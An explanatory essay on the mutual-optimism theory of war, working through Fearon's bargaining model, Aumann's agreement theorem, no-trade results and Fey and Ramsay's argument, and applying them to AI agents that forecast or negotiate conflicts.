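# Can rational AI agents go to war because both expect to win? Agreement theorems, no-trade results and the exchange of conflict forecasts

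## How opposed estimates of victory could lead to war

For half a century, historians and political scientists have used mutual optimism to explain war. On this account, two sides fight because each expects, based on its own information, to get more from war than from the settlement on offer. At least one side must have the odds wrong, since they cannot both be likely to win the same war. Beginning in the 1970s, game theorists proved that, under certain assumptions, rational agents cannot knowingly hold different estimates of the same event or knowingly bet against each other on it. These results challenge the explanation, but political scientists have argued since 2007 over whether a war is a bet of this kind.

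The argument now also applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Armed forces and companies have begun to use them for planning and negotiation. An agent that forecasts a conflict could, in principle, exchange its estimate or all of its reasoning with the agent on the other side, something governments close to war seldom do.

### The bargaining range

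In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon posed the inefficiency puzzle in the form that later work has mostly kept. A war ends with some division of the territory or rights in dispute, and by then both sides have lost lives and money. Both would have done better to agree on the same division at the start. The puzzle is why they do not, when they know before the fighting begins that it will bring losses. Fearon argues that a government's reason to find war attractive does not solve the puzzle, because it does not explain what kept the two sides from a deal that both would have preferred.

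A small model makes the puzzle exact. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, side 1 wins the whole prize with probability p and side 2 wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs side 1 an amount c1 and side 2 an amount c2, both greater than zero and both measured against the value of the prize. The lecture notes of the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, *National Security Strategy* (2014), derive the rest in a few lines:

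- Side 1 expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c1 from war, which is p − c1. It will refuse any smaller share.
- Side 2 expects 1 − p − c2, so it will refuse any deal that gives side 1 more than p + c2.
- Every division that gives side 1 a share between p − c1 and p + c2 therefore suits both sides better than war.

This set of divisions is the bargaining range. Its width is c1 + c2, so it exists whenever war costs anything. In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

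Even a side that is sure to lose keeps some bargaining power. With p = 1, side 1 expects 1 − c1 from war, so it may let side 2 keep a small share of the prize to avoid the losses of fighting. Slantchev also shows that the existing border need not lead to war, even if one side would rather fight than accept it. The two sides' expected values from war add up to less than 1, so at most one side can prefer war to the present division, and the other would rather move the border than fight.

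The model assumes that the sides do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes are often a problem. Governments can add money or other issues to a deal, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts that they could not split. The model also assumes that both sides know p, which is the assumption that matters here.

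### When no settlement satisfies both

The best-known account of how opposed estimates lead to war is the historian Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973 and now in a fourth edition. It traces most wars to a disagreement about relative strength. "Each of the opposing leaders expected victory," Blainey writes, adding that this was obviously impossible (the new edition is quoted in Geoffrey Lehmann's review, *The Paradoxes of War*). Blainey attributed much of this confidence to national moods and a habit of evading reality, so his theory is one of error. In the economist Donald Wittman's *How a War Ends* (1979), governments calculate rationally, and a war continues unless both believe that a settlement would leave them better off. Their estimates can differ without either being irrational, because each government has different information. Fighting then gives both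 sides evidence they can see, and the war can stop once their estimates are close enough.

How close is close enough follows from the model. Let side 1 believe that it would win with probability e1, and let side 2 believe that it would win with probability e2. Side 1 now demands at least e1 − c1 and side 2 demands at least e2 − c2. If the two demands add up to more than the prize, no division can meet both. That happens when

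e1 + e2 > 1 + c1 + c2.

Suppose side 1 puts its chance of winning at 0.7, side 2 puts its own at 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1 of the prize's value. The estimates sum to 1.3, which exceeds 1 plus the combined costs, or 1.2. Side 1 wants at least 0.6 of the prize and side 2 wants at least 0.5, so no division satisfies both. If the estimates were instead 0.6 and 0.55, they still could not both be right, since they sum to 1.15, but side 1 would accept 0.5 or more and side 2 would accept 0.45 or more. Any division that gives side 1 between 0.5 and 0.55 would then avoid war.

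The sides need not agree exactly to avoid war. Some settlement is acceptable to both as long as their estimates of victory sum to no more than 1 + c1 + c2, so higher costs of war leave room for more disagreement. Two probabilities can sum to 2 at most, so an acceptable settlement always exists if the combined costs equal or exceed the value of the prize. With costs of only 0.02 each, estimates of 0.6 and 0.45 already sum to too much, even though side 2 expects to lose. "Optimism" is therefore a slightly misleading word. As the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the two sides need not both think victory more likely than defeat; their estimates only have to be inconsistent with each other.

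Slantchev's notes break the disagreement into two parts. Suppose side 1 is either strong, with a high chance of winning, or weak, with a low one, and the two sides disagree about how likely it is to be strong. No settlement satisfies both if the gap between their beliefs, multiplied by the gap between the two chances of winning, exceeds the total cost of war. For example, suppose a strong side 1 wins with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.3. If side 1 is 80% sure that it is strong and side 2 puts the chance at only 30%, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which exceeds a total cost of 0.2. An untested weapon that might prove decisive widens the gap between the two chances of winning, so even a modest difference in beliefs can then rule out a settlement.

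The Russo-Japanese War is an example of this pattern. By Fearon's account, Russia's leaders thought before the war that their forces could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" is taken as 0.9, the two estimates sum to 1.4. A settlement acceptable to both sides would then have required their combined losses from fighting to equal at least 0.4 of the value of what was at stake. Japan had made repeated offers over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government, confident that its weaker rival would have to accept less, had conceded almost nothing.

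### Where the different estimates come from

Fearon lists several ways in which two governments could arrive at opposed estimates of victory. Leaders may believe their own patriotic rhetoric. Analysts may reach different forecasts from the same facts about weapons and tactics, because a war is too complicated to think through. Or each side may know things that the other does not. In 1904, for example, Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew its own reformed army better than Russia did. Under a strict definition of rationality, which Fearon takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi, agents with identical information should reach identical probabilities, so only the difference in information counts as a rational source of disagreement.

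A simple example illustrates the terms game theorists use to describe what an agent should conclude from its private information. Each side's troops are either good or poor, and each side can judge only its own. This gives four states of the world, each a full description of one way things might be. Before either side inspects its troops, both consider the four states equally likely. These starting probabilities are their prior, and because both sides share it, it is a common prior. If the two sides' troops are of the same quality, each side has an even chance of winning. Having better troops helps side 1 a great deal and side 2 somewhat less.

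| Side 1's troops | Side 2's troops | Side 1's true chance of winning | Side 1's estimate of its own victory | Side 2's estimate of its own victory | Sum of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| good | poor | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| poor | good | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| poor | poor | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When side 1 finds its troops good, it can rule out the two bottom rows but cannot tell the two top rows apart. An agent's information partition groups together the states it cannot tell apart. Side 1's partition consists of the top pair and the bottom pair, while side 2's puts the first row with the third and the second with the fourth. An agent's posterior is what its probabilities become once it knows which group it is in. Under Bayes' rule, the agent finds its chance of winning by averaging over the states in that group, weighted by their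 priors. Side 1 with good troops averages 0.5 and 0.9 and gets 0.7. Side 2 with good troops averages side 1's chances of 0.5 and 0.3, gets 0.4, and so gives itself 0.6.

These are the estimates that ruled out a settlement earlier. Both sides are overconfident through bad luck, not wishful thinking or a mistake in arithmetic. Over all four states the two estimates sum to exactly 1 on average, but in the top row each side has had encouraging news and has not seen the other's. If they could see both armies, they would agree that the odds were even, and with costs of 0.1 each, both would accept any share for side 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. Fearon therefore asks next why they do not simply show each other their armies, and answers that each has reason to exaggerate its strength or to hide it.

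The last term, common knowledge, describes a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. Fey and Ramsay's example is that Britain is an island, which no party to the Second World War could have thought was a secret. Two sides can both know a fact without its being common knowledge. In the top row of the table, each side has a good army, so both know that at least one army is good. But side 1 cannot rule out that side 2's troops are poor, in which case side 2 would not know whether either army was good. Side 1 therefore does not know that side 2 knows the fact. If a neutral inspector announced it in front of both sides, it would become common knowledge, even though neither side would learn anything new about the armies.

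### AI agents as forecasters of conflict

An AI agent could take the place of either side in this example, or advise it. Military staffs already use agents for related tasks. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in the trade outlet Breaking Defense, the US commands for the Pacific and Europe use AI agents to plan missions and run simulations, and the agents build scenarios in hours that used to take specialists weeks. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), Patrick Tucker reports on a tool that works closer to the battlefield. An agent that can simulate a campaign would need little further development to estimate the probability of its outcome.

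For a company, the conflict might be a lawsuit, with the damages as the prize and legal fees as the cost of war. Fearon notes that early economic studies of litigation explained expensive trials by the parties' differing expectations of the verdict. Companies also bargain outside court, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests language models on supply-chain deals with private information. Mid-tier models lost 3.43% of the available gains through poorly chosen terms and only 0.14% through failure to reach a deal. The small loss from failed deals is mildly encouraging, though the parties to a supply contract don't have the option of seizing the goods by force.

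An agent might also act for itself. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton applies the inefficiency puzzle to artificial general intelligences, hypothetical systems with abilities as broad as a person's, and argues that even very capable ones could fight wars that leave all of them worse off. Clifton lists private information as one of the causes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends this concern to AI agents in general and expects that, as they grow more capable, their incentives to keep secrets will limit the exchange of information more than any technical obstacle will. Unlike an agent acting for itself, an adviser asked only for the odds may report 0.7 and stop there, leaving a minister or a general to ask what the enemy's readiness to fight implies about the enemy's troops. The theory tends to overlook this difference.

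Would such agents, or the people they advise, see that both estimates cannot be right and settle? Fey and Ramsay argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war if war happens only when both sides choose it (a mutual-consent war), because rational agents learn from each other's willingness to fight. Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar reply, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), that optimism causes war through bargaining, when a confident side makes a low offer that only a weak rival would accept and the rival turns out to be strong. In a companion paper on unilateral war, which either side can start alone, Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism explains little, because in any such model some wars break out when only one side is optimistic.

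## Why rational agents cannot knowingly disagree or bet against each other

The argument over mutual optimism starts from a general theorem about beliefs. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if the two reached their estimates from quite different evidence and neither reveals any of it. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place.

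### The theorem and its proof

The proof depends mostly on the definition of common knowledge. Philosophers and mathematicians had already analyzed the idea in the late 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, but Aumann's definition makes the proof short. An agent's information partition divides the possible states into cells, which are groups of states the agent cannot tell apart. To build a set M, we start with side 1's cell at the true state. For each state in M, we add every state that side 2 could not rule out if that state were the true one. We then do the same for side 1, and keep alternating until there are no new states to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state in M. Each round of adding states corresponds to one more "knows that" in the chain.

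In the earlier example of the two armies, M contains all four states because side 1's cell contains two of them and side 2's cells add the other two. Side 1's estimate of its chance of victory is 0.7 if its troops are good and 0.4 if they are poor. This estimate is therefore not common knowledge, so the theorem does not rule out disagreement between the two sides.

For the proof, let A be the event that side 1 would win a war, Pr the shared prior, and q1 and q2 the two sides' posteriors for A. Suppose both posteriors are common knowledge.

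1. Divide M into side 1's cells. No cell lies partly outside M, because the procedure that built M brings in the whole of a cell once it reaches any state in it. The cells do not overlap, so together they cover M exactly once.
2. Side 1's posterior equals q1 in every one of these cells, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. For each cell C, then, Pr(A and C) = q1 × Pr(C).
3. Add these equations over all of side 1's cells in M. The result is Pr(A and M) = q1 × Pr(M), so q1 is the prior probability of A given M.
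4. Repeat the steps for side 2. Its cells divide M differently, but they cover the same M, so q2 is also the prior probability of A given M. Therefore q1 = q2.

The addition in the third step is just averaging. If a forecaster would say 60% after a good report and 60% after a bad one, the forecast before the report must also be 60%. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in a survey also titled *Agreeing to Disagree*, note that the same argument works for the expected value of any quantity. It therefore covers the two armies, where a state determines side 1's chance of winning but not who wins.

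The common prior makes the last two steps end in the same number. If the sides had different priors, q1 would be side 1's prior probability of A given M and q2 would be side 2's, and the two could differ. Aumann acknowledged that the theorem might count as evidence against common priors, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities. But this evidence is not conclusive, because such people may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

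The addition also requires cells that do not overlap, and careless reasoners can have cells that do. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, imagines scientists who would notice gamma rays if the ozone layer were decaying, but would never notice their absence. They know when the layer is decaying but remain in doubt when it is intact, although a perfect reasoner would take the absence of gamma rays as proof that it is intact. Decay then belongs to both of their cells, so adding up over the cells would count it twice.

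Aumann also assumes that each side knows how the other gets its information, though not what the other has learned. This assumption is weaker than it may seem, because a full description of a state already includes who learns what in it.

### Why knowing a rival's estimate is not enough

Readers often shorten the assumption of common knowledge to "each side knows the other's estimate", which is a weaker condition. Aumann gives a small example in which this weaker condition holds but the posteriors still differ. Recast as a forecast of war, the example has four equally likely states.

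| State | Would side 1 win? | States side 1 cannot rule out | Side 1's estimate that side 1 wins | States side 2 cannot rule out | Side 2's estimate that side 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | a, b | 1/2 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| b | no | a, b | 1/2 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| c | no | c, d | 1/2 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| d | yes | c, d | 1/2 | d | 1 |

Let the true state be a. Side 1 thinks the state is a or b. Side 2 puts side 1's chance of victory at 1/3 in both, so side 1 knows side 2's estimate. Side 2 also knows side 1's estimate, which is 1/2 in every state, yet they disagree. Side 2 gives itself a 2/3 chance of victory, so the two sides' estimates of their own success sum to 7/6, or about 1.17. If war cost each side 0.05 of the prize, no settlement would satisfy both.

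Side 2 does not know that side 1 knows side 2's estimate, which is the next step in the chain. Side 2 cannot rule out state c, and in state c side 1 could not rule out state d, where side 2 would be certain that side 1 wins.

Now suppose side 2 announces its estimate of 1/3. Side 1 had already worked out this number, but the announcement publicly eliminates state d. In state c, side 1 would now know that it was going to lose and would report a probability of zero. Side 1 instead reports 1/2 again. Side 2 already knew that side 1's earlier estimate was 1/2, but hearing the same number after the announcement lets it eliminate c. Only a and b remain, so side 2 moves to 1/2 and a settlement becomes possible.

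People can also exchange estimates without learning how much evidence is behind them. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately sees some tosses. One head gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, and one tail gives 1/3. If both know that each saw a single toss, they can exchange these figures, infer that there was one head and one tail, and agree on 1/2. But three heads and a tail also give 2/3, and one head and three tails also give 1/3. When neither person knows how many tosses the other saw, each may reasonably give more weight to their own, and one exchange may not bring them to agreement. Further exchanges eventually will if each trusts the other's reports, but they would agree immediately if they shared the results of their tosses.

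Exact common knowledge is a demanding condition. However, *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) restates a theorem that agents who come close to common knowledge of their posteriors must also come close to agreement.

### Opposite sides of a threshold

People who bet usually don't tell each other their probabilities. Someone who takes an even-money bet on an event reveals only a belief that its probability is at least one half. The proof also covers this case with almost no change. Suppose it is common knowledge that side 1's posterior is at least t and that side 2's is below t. For each of side 1's cells C in M, Pr(A and C) is at least t × Pr(C). Summing over these cells shows that the prior probability of A given M is at least t. Summing over side 2's cells shows that the same probability is below t, which is a contradiction.

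Two agents can therefore have common knowledge that their posteriors lie on opposite sides of a threshold only if they have different priors. For example, if side 1 has a prior of 0.7, side 2 has a prior of 0.4 and neither has any private information, they can announce these numbers to each other indefinitely without either having a reason to change its estimate.

The direction of the disagreement matters because, as Bonanno and Nehring point out, it can be common knowledge that two estimates differ even with a common prior. Suppose both sides give side 1 an even chance of winning, and side 2 then tests a weapon. Both sides know about the test, but only side 2 knows the result. A success would lower side 1's chance to 0.3 and a failure would raise it to 0.7. Side 1's estimate is still 0.5 and side 2's is not. Both sides know this, and each knows that the other knows it. But side 1 cannot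 tell whether side 2's estimate is higher or lower, so it is not common knowledge which side is more optimistic. Side 1 would also be foolish to let side 2 choose which way to bet.

Parties with different priors may still not bet. Morris shows in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* that when both parties may also have private information, and it varies smoothly enough, there is a range of odds at which neither will bet in either direction, because each wants a margin of safety against what the other might know.

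### Accepting a bet as evidence

The no-trade theorems of the early 1980s extended this reasoning from agents' beliefs to their actions. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982), traders have already exchanged goods until no further trade could help one of them without hurting another. Each then receives private information. The traders are either indifferent or averse to risk, and they agree on how to interpret new evidence. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, nobody expects to gain from it. If the traders are averse to risk, they do not trade at all.

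The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a trade were acceptable to everyone throughout M and strictly better for one of them. Before any information arrived, the traders could have agreed to carry out that trade if the true state turned out to lie in M, and otherwise to do nothing. That agreement would have benefited someone and harmed nobody, which contradicts the assumption that the traders had already used every such opportunity.

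This argument requires slightly less than a common prior. The traders may start with different probabilities for the event, as long as they have already traded on the difference and agree on what the new evidence means. Two governments with different priors have had no such earlier market, so this weaker assumption is of limited use for explaining peace.

Milgrom and Stokey's example shows how an agent should treat a rival's willingness to bet. Agent 1 can bet one dollar on an event at even odds, and agent 2 can take the other side. One of five possible signals occurs, and each agent learns only roughly which one.

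| Signal | Prior probability of the signal | Chance of the event given the signal | What agent 1 learns | What agent 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. Agent 1 learns "3 or 4" and assigns the event a probability of 2/3. Agent 2 learns "2 or 3" and assigns it 1/3. If they act on these probabilities alone, both bet, and each expects to make money from the other.

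A somewhat more careful agent 1 would ask whether it can learn anything from agent 2's acceptance. Based on its own information, agent 2 would accept after either signal 3 or signal 4, so agent 1 seems to learn nothing and still bets. Agent 1's mistake is to ignore that agent 2 can reason about agent 1 as well.

- After signal 1, agent 2 knows that the event is likely and refuses. If agent 1 has learned "1 or 2" and agent 2 accepts, the signal must be 2, which is bad for agent 1. So agent 1 should refuse whenever it learns "1 or 2".
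- After signal 5, agent 1 knows that the event is unlikely and refuses. If agent 2 has learned "4 or 5" and agent 1 accepts, the signal must be 4, which is bad for agent 2. So agent 2 should refuse whenever it learns "4 or 5".
- Both can now accept only after signal 3, when the event has exactly an even chance and neither expects to gain. The slightest dislike of risk is enough to stop the bet.

An agent that reasons in this way conditions on the rival's choice. It judges its action by what would be true of the rival in the cases where that action makes a difference. Agent 1's bet takes effect only if agent 2 accepts it, so agent 1 should use the probability of the event given that agent 2 accepts, rather than its original 2/3.

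James Sebenius and John Geanakoplos proved a similar but less general result in 1983. By Geanakoplos's later account, they showed that agents with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they will bet against each other. Bonanno and Nehring connect this result to the threshold argument by noting that two agents who are indifferent to risk can both expect to profit from a bet only if one values the same payment above zero and the other values it below zero.

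Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, reached the same conclusion for a market in which traders learn from the price, without assuming that they know what each of the others is doing. The market is purely speculative, meaning that the traders' gains sum to zero and nobody uses it to insure something they already own. A trader who expected to lose would stay out, so every trader's expected gain is zero or more. Averaged over the traders' private signals, these expected gains must also sum to zero, so each is zero. Tirole compares this to a seminar speaker who offers to bet that a proposition is true. Only a listener with a counterexample would accept, so the speaker, realizing this, should withdraw the offer.

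Tirole lists four cases in which traders can still speculate: some enjoy risk, they have different priors, some are irrational, or some want insurance. War seldom serves as insurance, and the bargaining model already assumes that neither side enjoys risk. That leaves different priors and irrationality as the exceptions most likely to matter for war.

The theory is more useful for rivals when it concerns actions rather than beliefs. Aumann's posteriors become common knowledge when two people tell each other their estimates and trust each other, but governments in a dispute have little reason for such trust. A completed bet does not require it, because each party can see that the other has put money at risk. Only the final acceptance provides this evidence, since a threat to accept could be a bluff.

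### War as a bet with a negative sum

War fits this framework quite well. Suppose a settlement would give side 1 a share x of a prize worth 1. If side 1 fights instead, it gains 1 − x if it wins and loses x if it doesn't, while side 2's gains and losses are the reverse. These sum to zero, as in an ordinary bet. But the sides also lose c1 and c2 by fighting, so whoever wins, together they end up worse off by c1 + c2 than under the settlement.

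Side 1 prefers war if it puts the probability of its own victory above x + c1. Side 2 prefers war if it puts that same probability below x − c2. If both prefer war, their estimates lie on opposite sides of x and differ by more than c1 + c2. With a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge that both prefer war. The costs also remove the exception that Milgrom and Stokey had to allow after signal 3, because risk-neutral agents may accept a bet with zero expected value but will not accept one with negative expected value.

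In the example of the two armies, suppose both have good troops, they estimate their own chances of winning at 0.7 and 0.6, and war costs each side 0.1. Side 1 then expects 0.6 from war and side 2 expects 0.5, so both prefer fighting to a settlement that gives them 0.55 and 0.45. If side 2's troops were poor, it would expect only 0.2 from war and would accept the settlement. When side 2 is willing to fight, side 1 can therefore infer that side 2's troops are good. Side 1 then lowers its estimate of its chance of winning to 0.5, which makes war worth only 0.4 to it, so it prefers the settlement. Side 2 can infer in the same way that side 1's troops are good.

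Turning down a war differs from turning down a bet in two ways. Someone who turns down a bet keeps a known sum of money, while a government that turns down a war gets a peace of uncertain value, and each side may have private information about how the negotiations will go. Fey and Ramsay extend the no-trade argument to this case. They let the settlement vary with the state of the world but require the two shares to sum to 1 in every state, so war still leaves the two sides worse off than peace by a total of c1 + c2. They also assume that the terms do not depend on what either side does to bring about the talks. If the side that asks for talks gets worse terms for asking, it gives something up to avoid war, and declining to fight is no longer like declining to bet.

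The other difference is that a bet requires both parties' consent and a war does not. An invaded country is at war even if it would have preferred to settle, so its resistance is only weak evidence that it expected to do better by fighting than by accepting the last offer. The no-trade proof requires two inequalities, one from each party's willingness to go ahead, and an attack establishes only the attacker's.

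## The case that mutual optimism cannot cause war

Fey and Ramsay obtain both inequalities by studying mutual-consent wars, which either side can prevent by choosing to settle. They introduce the argument with a game of dice.

### A contest that nobody accepts

Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own number. They then announce, at the same time, whether they agree to a contest. If both agree, each pays a small cost c, which is less than 1/6. The player with the higher number also gains 1 and the other loses 1, while in a tie neither gains nor loses anything further. If either declines, both get zero.

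A naive player assumes that the other die is equally likely to show any number. Three numbers are lower than 4 and two are higher, so with a 4 the contest seems to be worth 3/6 − 2/6, or 1/6, before the cost. Since c is below 1/6, the player accepts. A 5 seems to be worth 1/2 and a 6 seems worth 5/6, while a 3 seems to lose 1/6. Naive players therefore accept with a 4, 5 or 6. Each does so half the time, so two naive players have a contest in a quarter of games.

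A naive player who accepts expects to gain 1/2 − c, averaged over those three numbers. But one player's winnings are the other's losses, so each player loses an average of c per contest. Naive players forget that a contest takes place only if the other player has also accepted, which makes high numbers on the other die more likely. The next table gives the true value of a contest, before the cost, for different rules the opponent might follow.

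| Own number | Opponent accepts with any number | Opponent accepts with 4, 5 or 6 | Opponent accepts with 5 or 6 | Opponent accepts only with 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1/6 | −2/3 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | +1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 6 | +5/6 | +2/3 | +1/2 | 0 |

If Alice has a 4, she can at best tie against a naive Bob, so she declines. Bob reasons the same way, so both now accept only with a 5 or 6. A player with a 5 can then only tie or lose, so they both decline with a 5 too. If both accept only with a 6, every contest is a tie and each player bears the cost c, so even a player with a 6 declines. Fey and Ramsay eliminate one number at a time, but a player with a 5 should already decline against an opponent who accepts with 4, 5 or 6, because the possible wins and losses cancel and leave only the cost.

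A shorter argument covers every possible strategy. Suppose contests sometimes happen, and consider the lowest number with which either player ever accepts. A player who accepts with that number never meets a lower one, so they can only tie or lose and would do better to decline. The two strategies are therefore not an equilibrium. This holds for any cost above zero.

A player with a 6 cannot lose. Against an opponent who accepts with 4, 5 or 6, accepting with a 6 is worth 2/3 − c, so the player should accept. Declining makes sense only if the player trusts the opponent to have followed the reasoning to its end. Two AI agents would need the same trust in each other, or at least one of them would keep accepting with its best information. The argument also requires that a contest take place only if both players consent, since a player who could force one alone would do so with a 6.

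In the military version, each of two countries receives a private report on the quality of its troops or the reliability of its allies, and a good report corresponds to a high roll.

### What the model assumes

In the general model, each state of the world ω determines three pairs of numbers:

- p1(ω) and p2(ω), the two sides' chances of winning a war, which sum to 1;
- r1(ω) and r2(ω), the shares of the prize that they would get from a settlement, which also sum to 1;
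- c1(ω) and c2(ω), their costs of fighting, which are both greater than zero.

A side is willing to fight only if, on average across the states it cannot rule out, its chance of winning is at least as large as its share from a settlement plus its cost of fighting. It may be unsure about any of these three quantities, including its own cost.

The settlement shares can represent the outcome of almost any negotiation, whether the sides exchange offers for months or hand the dispute to a mediator. Whatever the procedure and however each side would behave in it, every state ω leads to some division of the prize, and r1(ω) and r2(ω) are the two sides' shares. Fey and Ramsay therefore call their result "game free".

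In the earlier example of the two armies, sides with good troops put their own chances of victory at 0.7 and 0.6, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose that talks would give each side a share equal to its true chance of winning. Side 1 then expects 0.7 from a settlement and 0.6 from war, while side 2 expects 0.6 from a settlement and 0.5 from war. Neither wants to fight, even though their estimates of victory sum to 1.3. Opposed estimates of victory create a conflict only if hidden strength affects the settlement less than it affects the outcome of a war, as it would if the terms were fixed in advance.

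The theorem also requires three conditions on information, one of which is that the sides have a common prior. Fey and Ramsay defend this condition by counting as information everything that might lead people to different beliefs, including their personal background and their advisers.

Each side's information must also form a partition, which amounts to assuming that it draws every conclusion its information supports. Imagine five states numbered in a row and an agent that can only narrow the truth down to the actual state and its neighbors. In state 2, it considers 1, 2 and 3 possible. But in state 1 it would have ruled out 3, which it has not done, so the state cannot be 1. In state 3 it would have considered 4 possible, and it does not, so the state cannot be 3 either. An agent that stops at "1, 2 or 3" has not finished reasoning. (A second theorem in the same paper tolerates some lapses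 of reasoning, but not this one.)

Finally, war must be a public event, meaning both sides know whenever it occurs. Formally, the states in which war occurs must make up whole cells of each side's partition, which makes war common knowledge when it happens.

The remaining assumptions concern what the sides can do. Each side can bring about the settlement even if its rival stands firm, so war occurs only if both stand firm. The terms of the settlement are the same whichever side brings it about, and neither side can improve its odds in war by attacking first.

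### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 states that under these conditions no game has a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium in which war occurs. In a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, each side has a plan for every piece of information it might receive, and neither could do better by changing its plan while the rival keeps its own. The proof follows the one for Aumann's theorem, with the states in which war occurs in place of the states that are common knowledge.

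1. Suppose there is an equilibrium with war, and let W be the set of states in which war occurs. Take any of side 1's cells in W. Side 1 could have secured the settlement there but chose to fight, so in that cell its average p1 is at least its average r1 plus its average c1.
2. Because war is a public event, side 1's cells cover W exactly, without overlapping. Averaging over them shows that the same inequality holds for W as a whole: E[p1 | W] ≥ E[r1 | W] + E[c1 | W], where E[p1 | W] is the average of p1 over the states in W.
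3. Side 2's cells divide W differently but also cover it exactly, so E[p2 | W] ≥ E[r2 | W] + E[c2 | W].
4. Add the two inequalities. The chances of winning sum to 1 in every state, so the left side is 1. The settlement shares also sum to 1, so the right side is 1 plus the expected costs of war. Since those costs are positive, 1 would have to be at least as large as a number greater than 1.

The contradiction arises with any positive cost of war, however small. In the simple bargaining model, opposed estimates could rule out a settlement if costs were low enough. Here they cannot cause war, because each side also learns from the other's willingness to fight. The sides may still begin with opposed estimates, but they cannot both act on them in equilibrium.

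Fey and Ramsay point out that the result covers Wittman's version of mutual optimism, in which the settlement gives side 1 the same share in every state of the world. No such share, however lopsided, leads both sides to fight. The result also holds whether the sides choose at the same time or in turn, and even if they sometimes choose at random. Talks can be costly too, as long as war costs more.

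The public-event condition is the hardest to accept. Taken literally, it means that when a side decides to stand firm, it already knows that its rival will do the same. Alice and Bob do not know this about each other, and their contest still unravels. Slantchev and Tarar (2010) reject Fey and Ramsay's conclusion in *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"*, but they call the mathematical logic "impeccable". Their own proof for a small version of the model does not use this condition.

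In that version, side 2 knows whether it is strong or weak and side 1 does not. Side 1 moves first and either settles or stands firm. If it stands firm, side 2 makes the same choice. For example, a strong side 2 wins with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, a settlement splits a prize worth 1 evenly, and side 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that side 2 is strong. Side 1 then puts its own chance of winning at 0.66 and expects 0.56 from war, more than the 0.5 it would get from a settlement. If side 2 is strong, it expects 0.6 from war, so both sides are optimistic.

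Yet side 1 should settle, however small the chance that side 2 is strong. If side 2 is weak, it will settle, and side 1 will get 0.5 whether or not it stands firm. Side 1's choice matters only if side 2 is strong, and war is then worth 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2, to side 1, which is less than the 0.5 it gets by settling. In any state in which side 2 would rather fight, side 1 must be worse off fighting, because war leaves the two sides with less in total than the settlement does.

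The same reasoning applies when both sides have private information. Each side can ignore the states in which its rival would settle anyway and average over those in which the rival would stand firm. Adding the two sides' results leads to the contradiction in step 4 without assuming that either side knew war was coming, so the theorem is somewhat stronger than its statement suggests.

### Why Fey and Ramsay chose these assumptions

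Real governments cannot usually stop a war by asking for talks, and Fey and Ramsay do not claim that they can. They want to isolate mutual optimism from the many other possible causes of war. If two sides are optimistic and also fear a surprise attack, a war between them shows little about optimism. Fey and Ramsay therefore look for a setting in which peace holds whenever mutual optimism is absent, so that any war that occurs must be due to it.

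Fey and Ramsay assume that either side can secure the settlement, which leaves mutual optimism as the only possible cause of war. Without mutual optimism, at least one side prefers the settlement to war and secures it. When both sides are optimistic, each prefers war on its own information, so on the traditional account they should fight. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) call this a "thought experiment" and say they did not mean it as a realistic model of conflict. They argue that if mutual optimism cannot produce war even where nothing else could, it is doubtful as an explanation elsewhere.

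This is a reasonable test of the traditional account, in which incompatible expectations are enough to make both sides choose war. It is less clearly a reasonable test of accounts in which optimism affects what each side demands, because neither side can make demands in the model.

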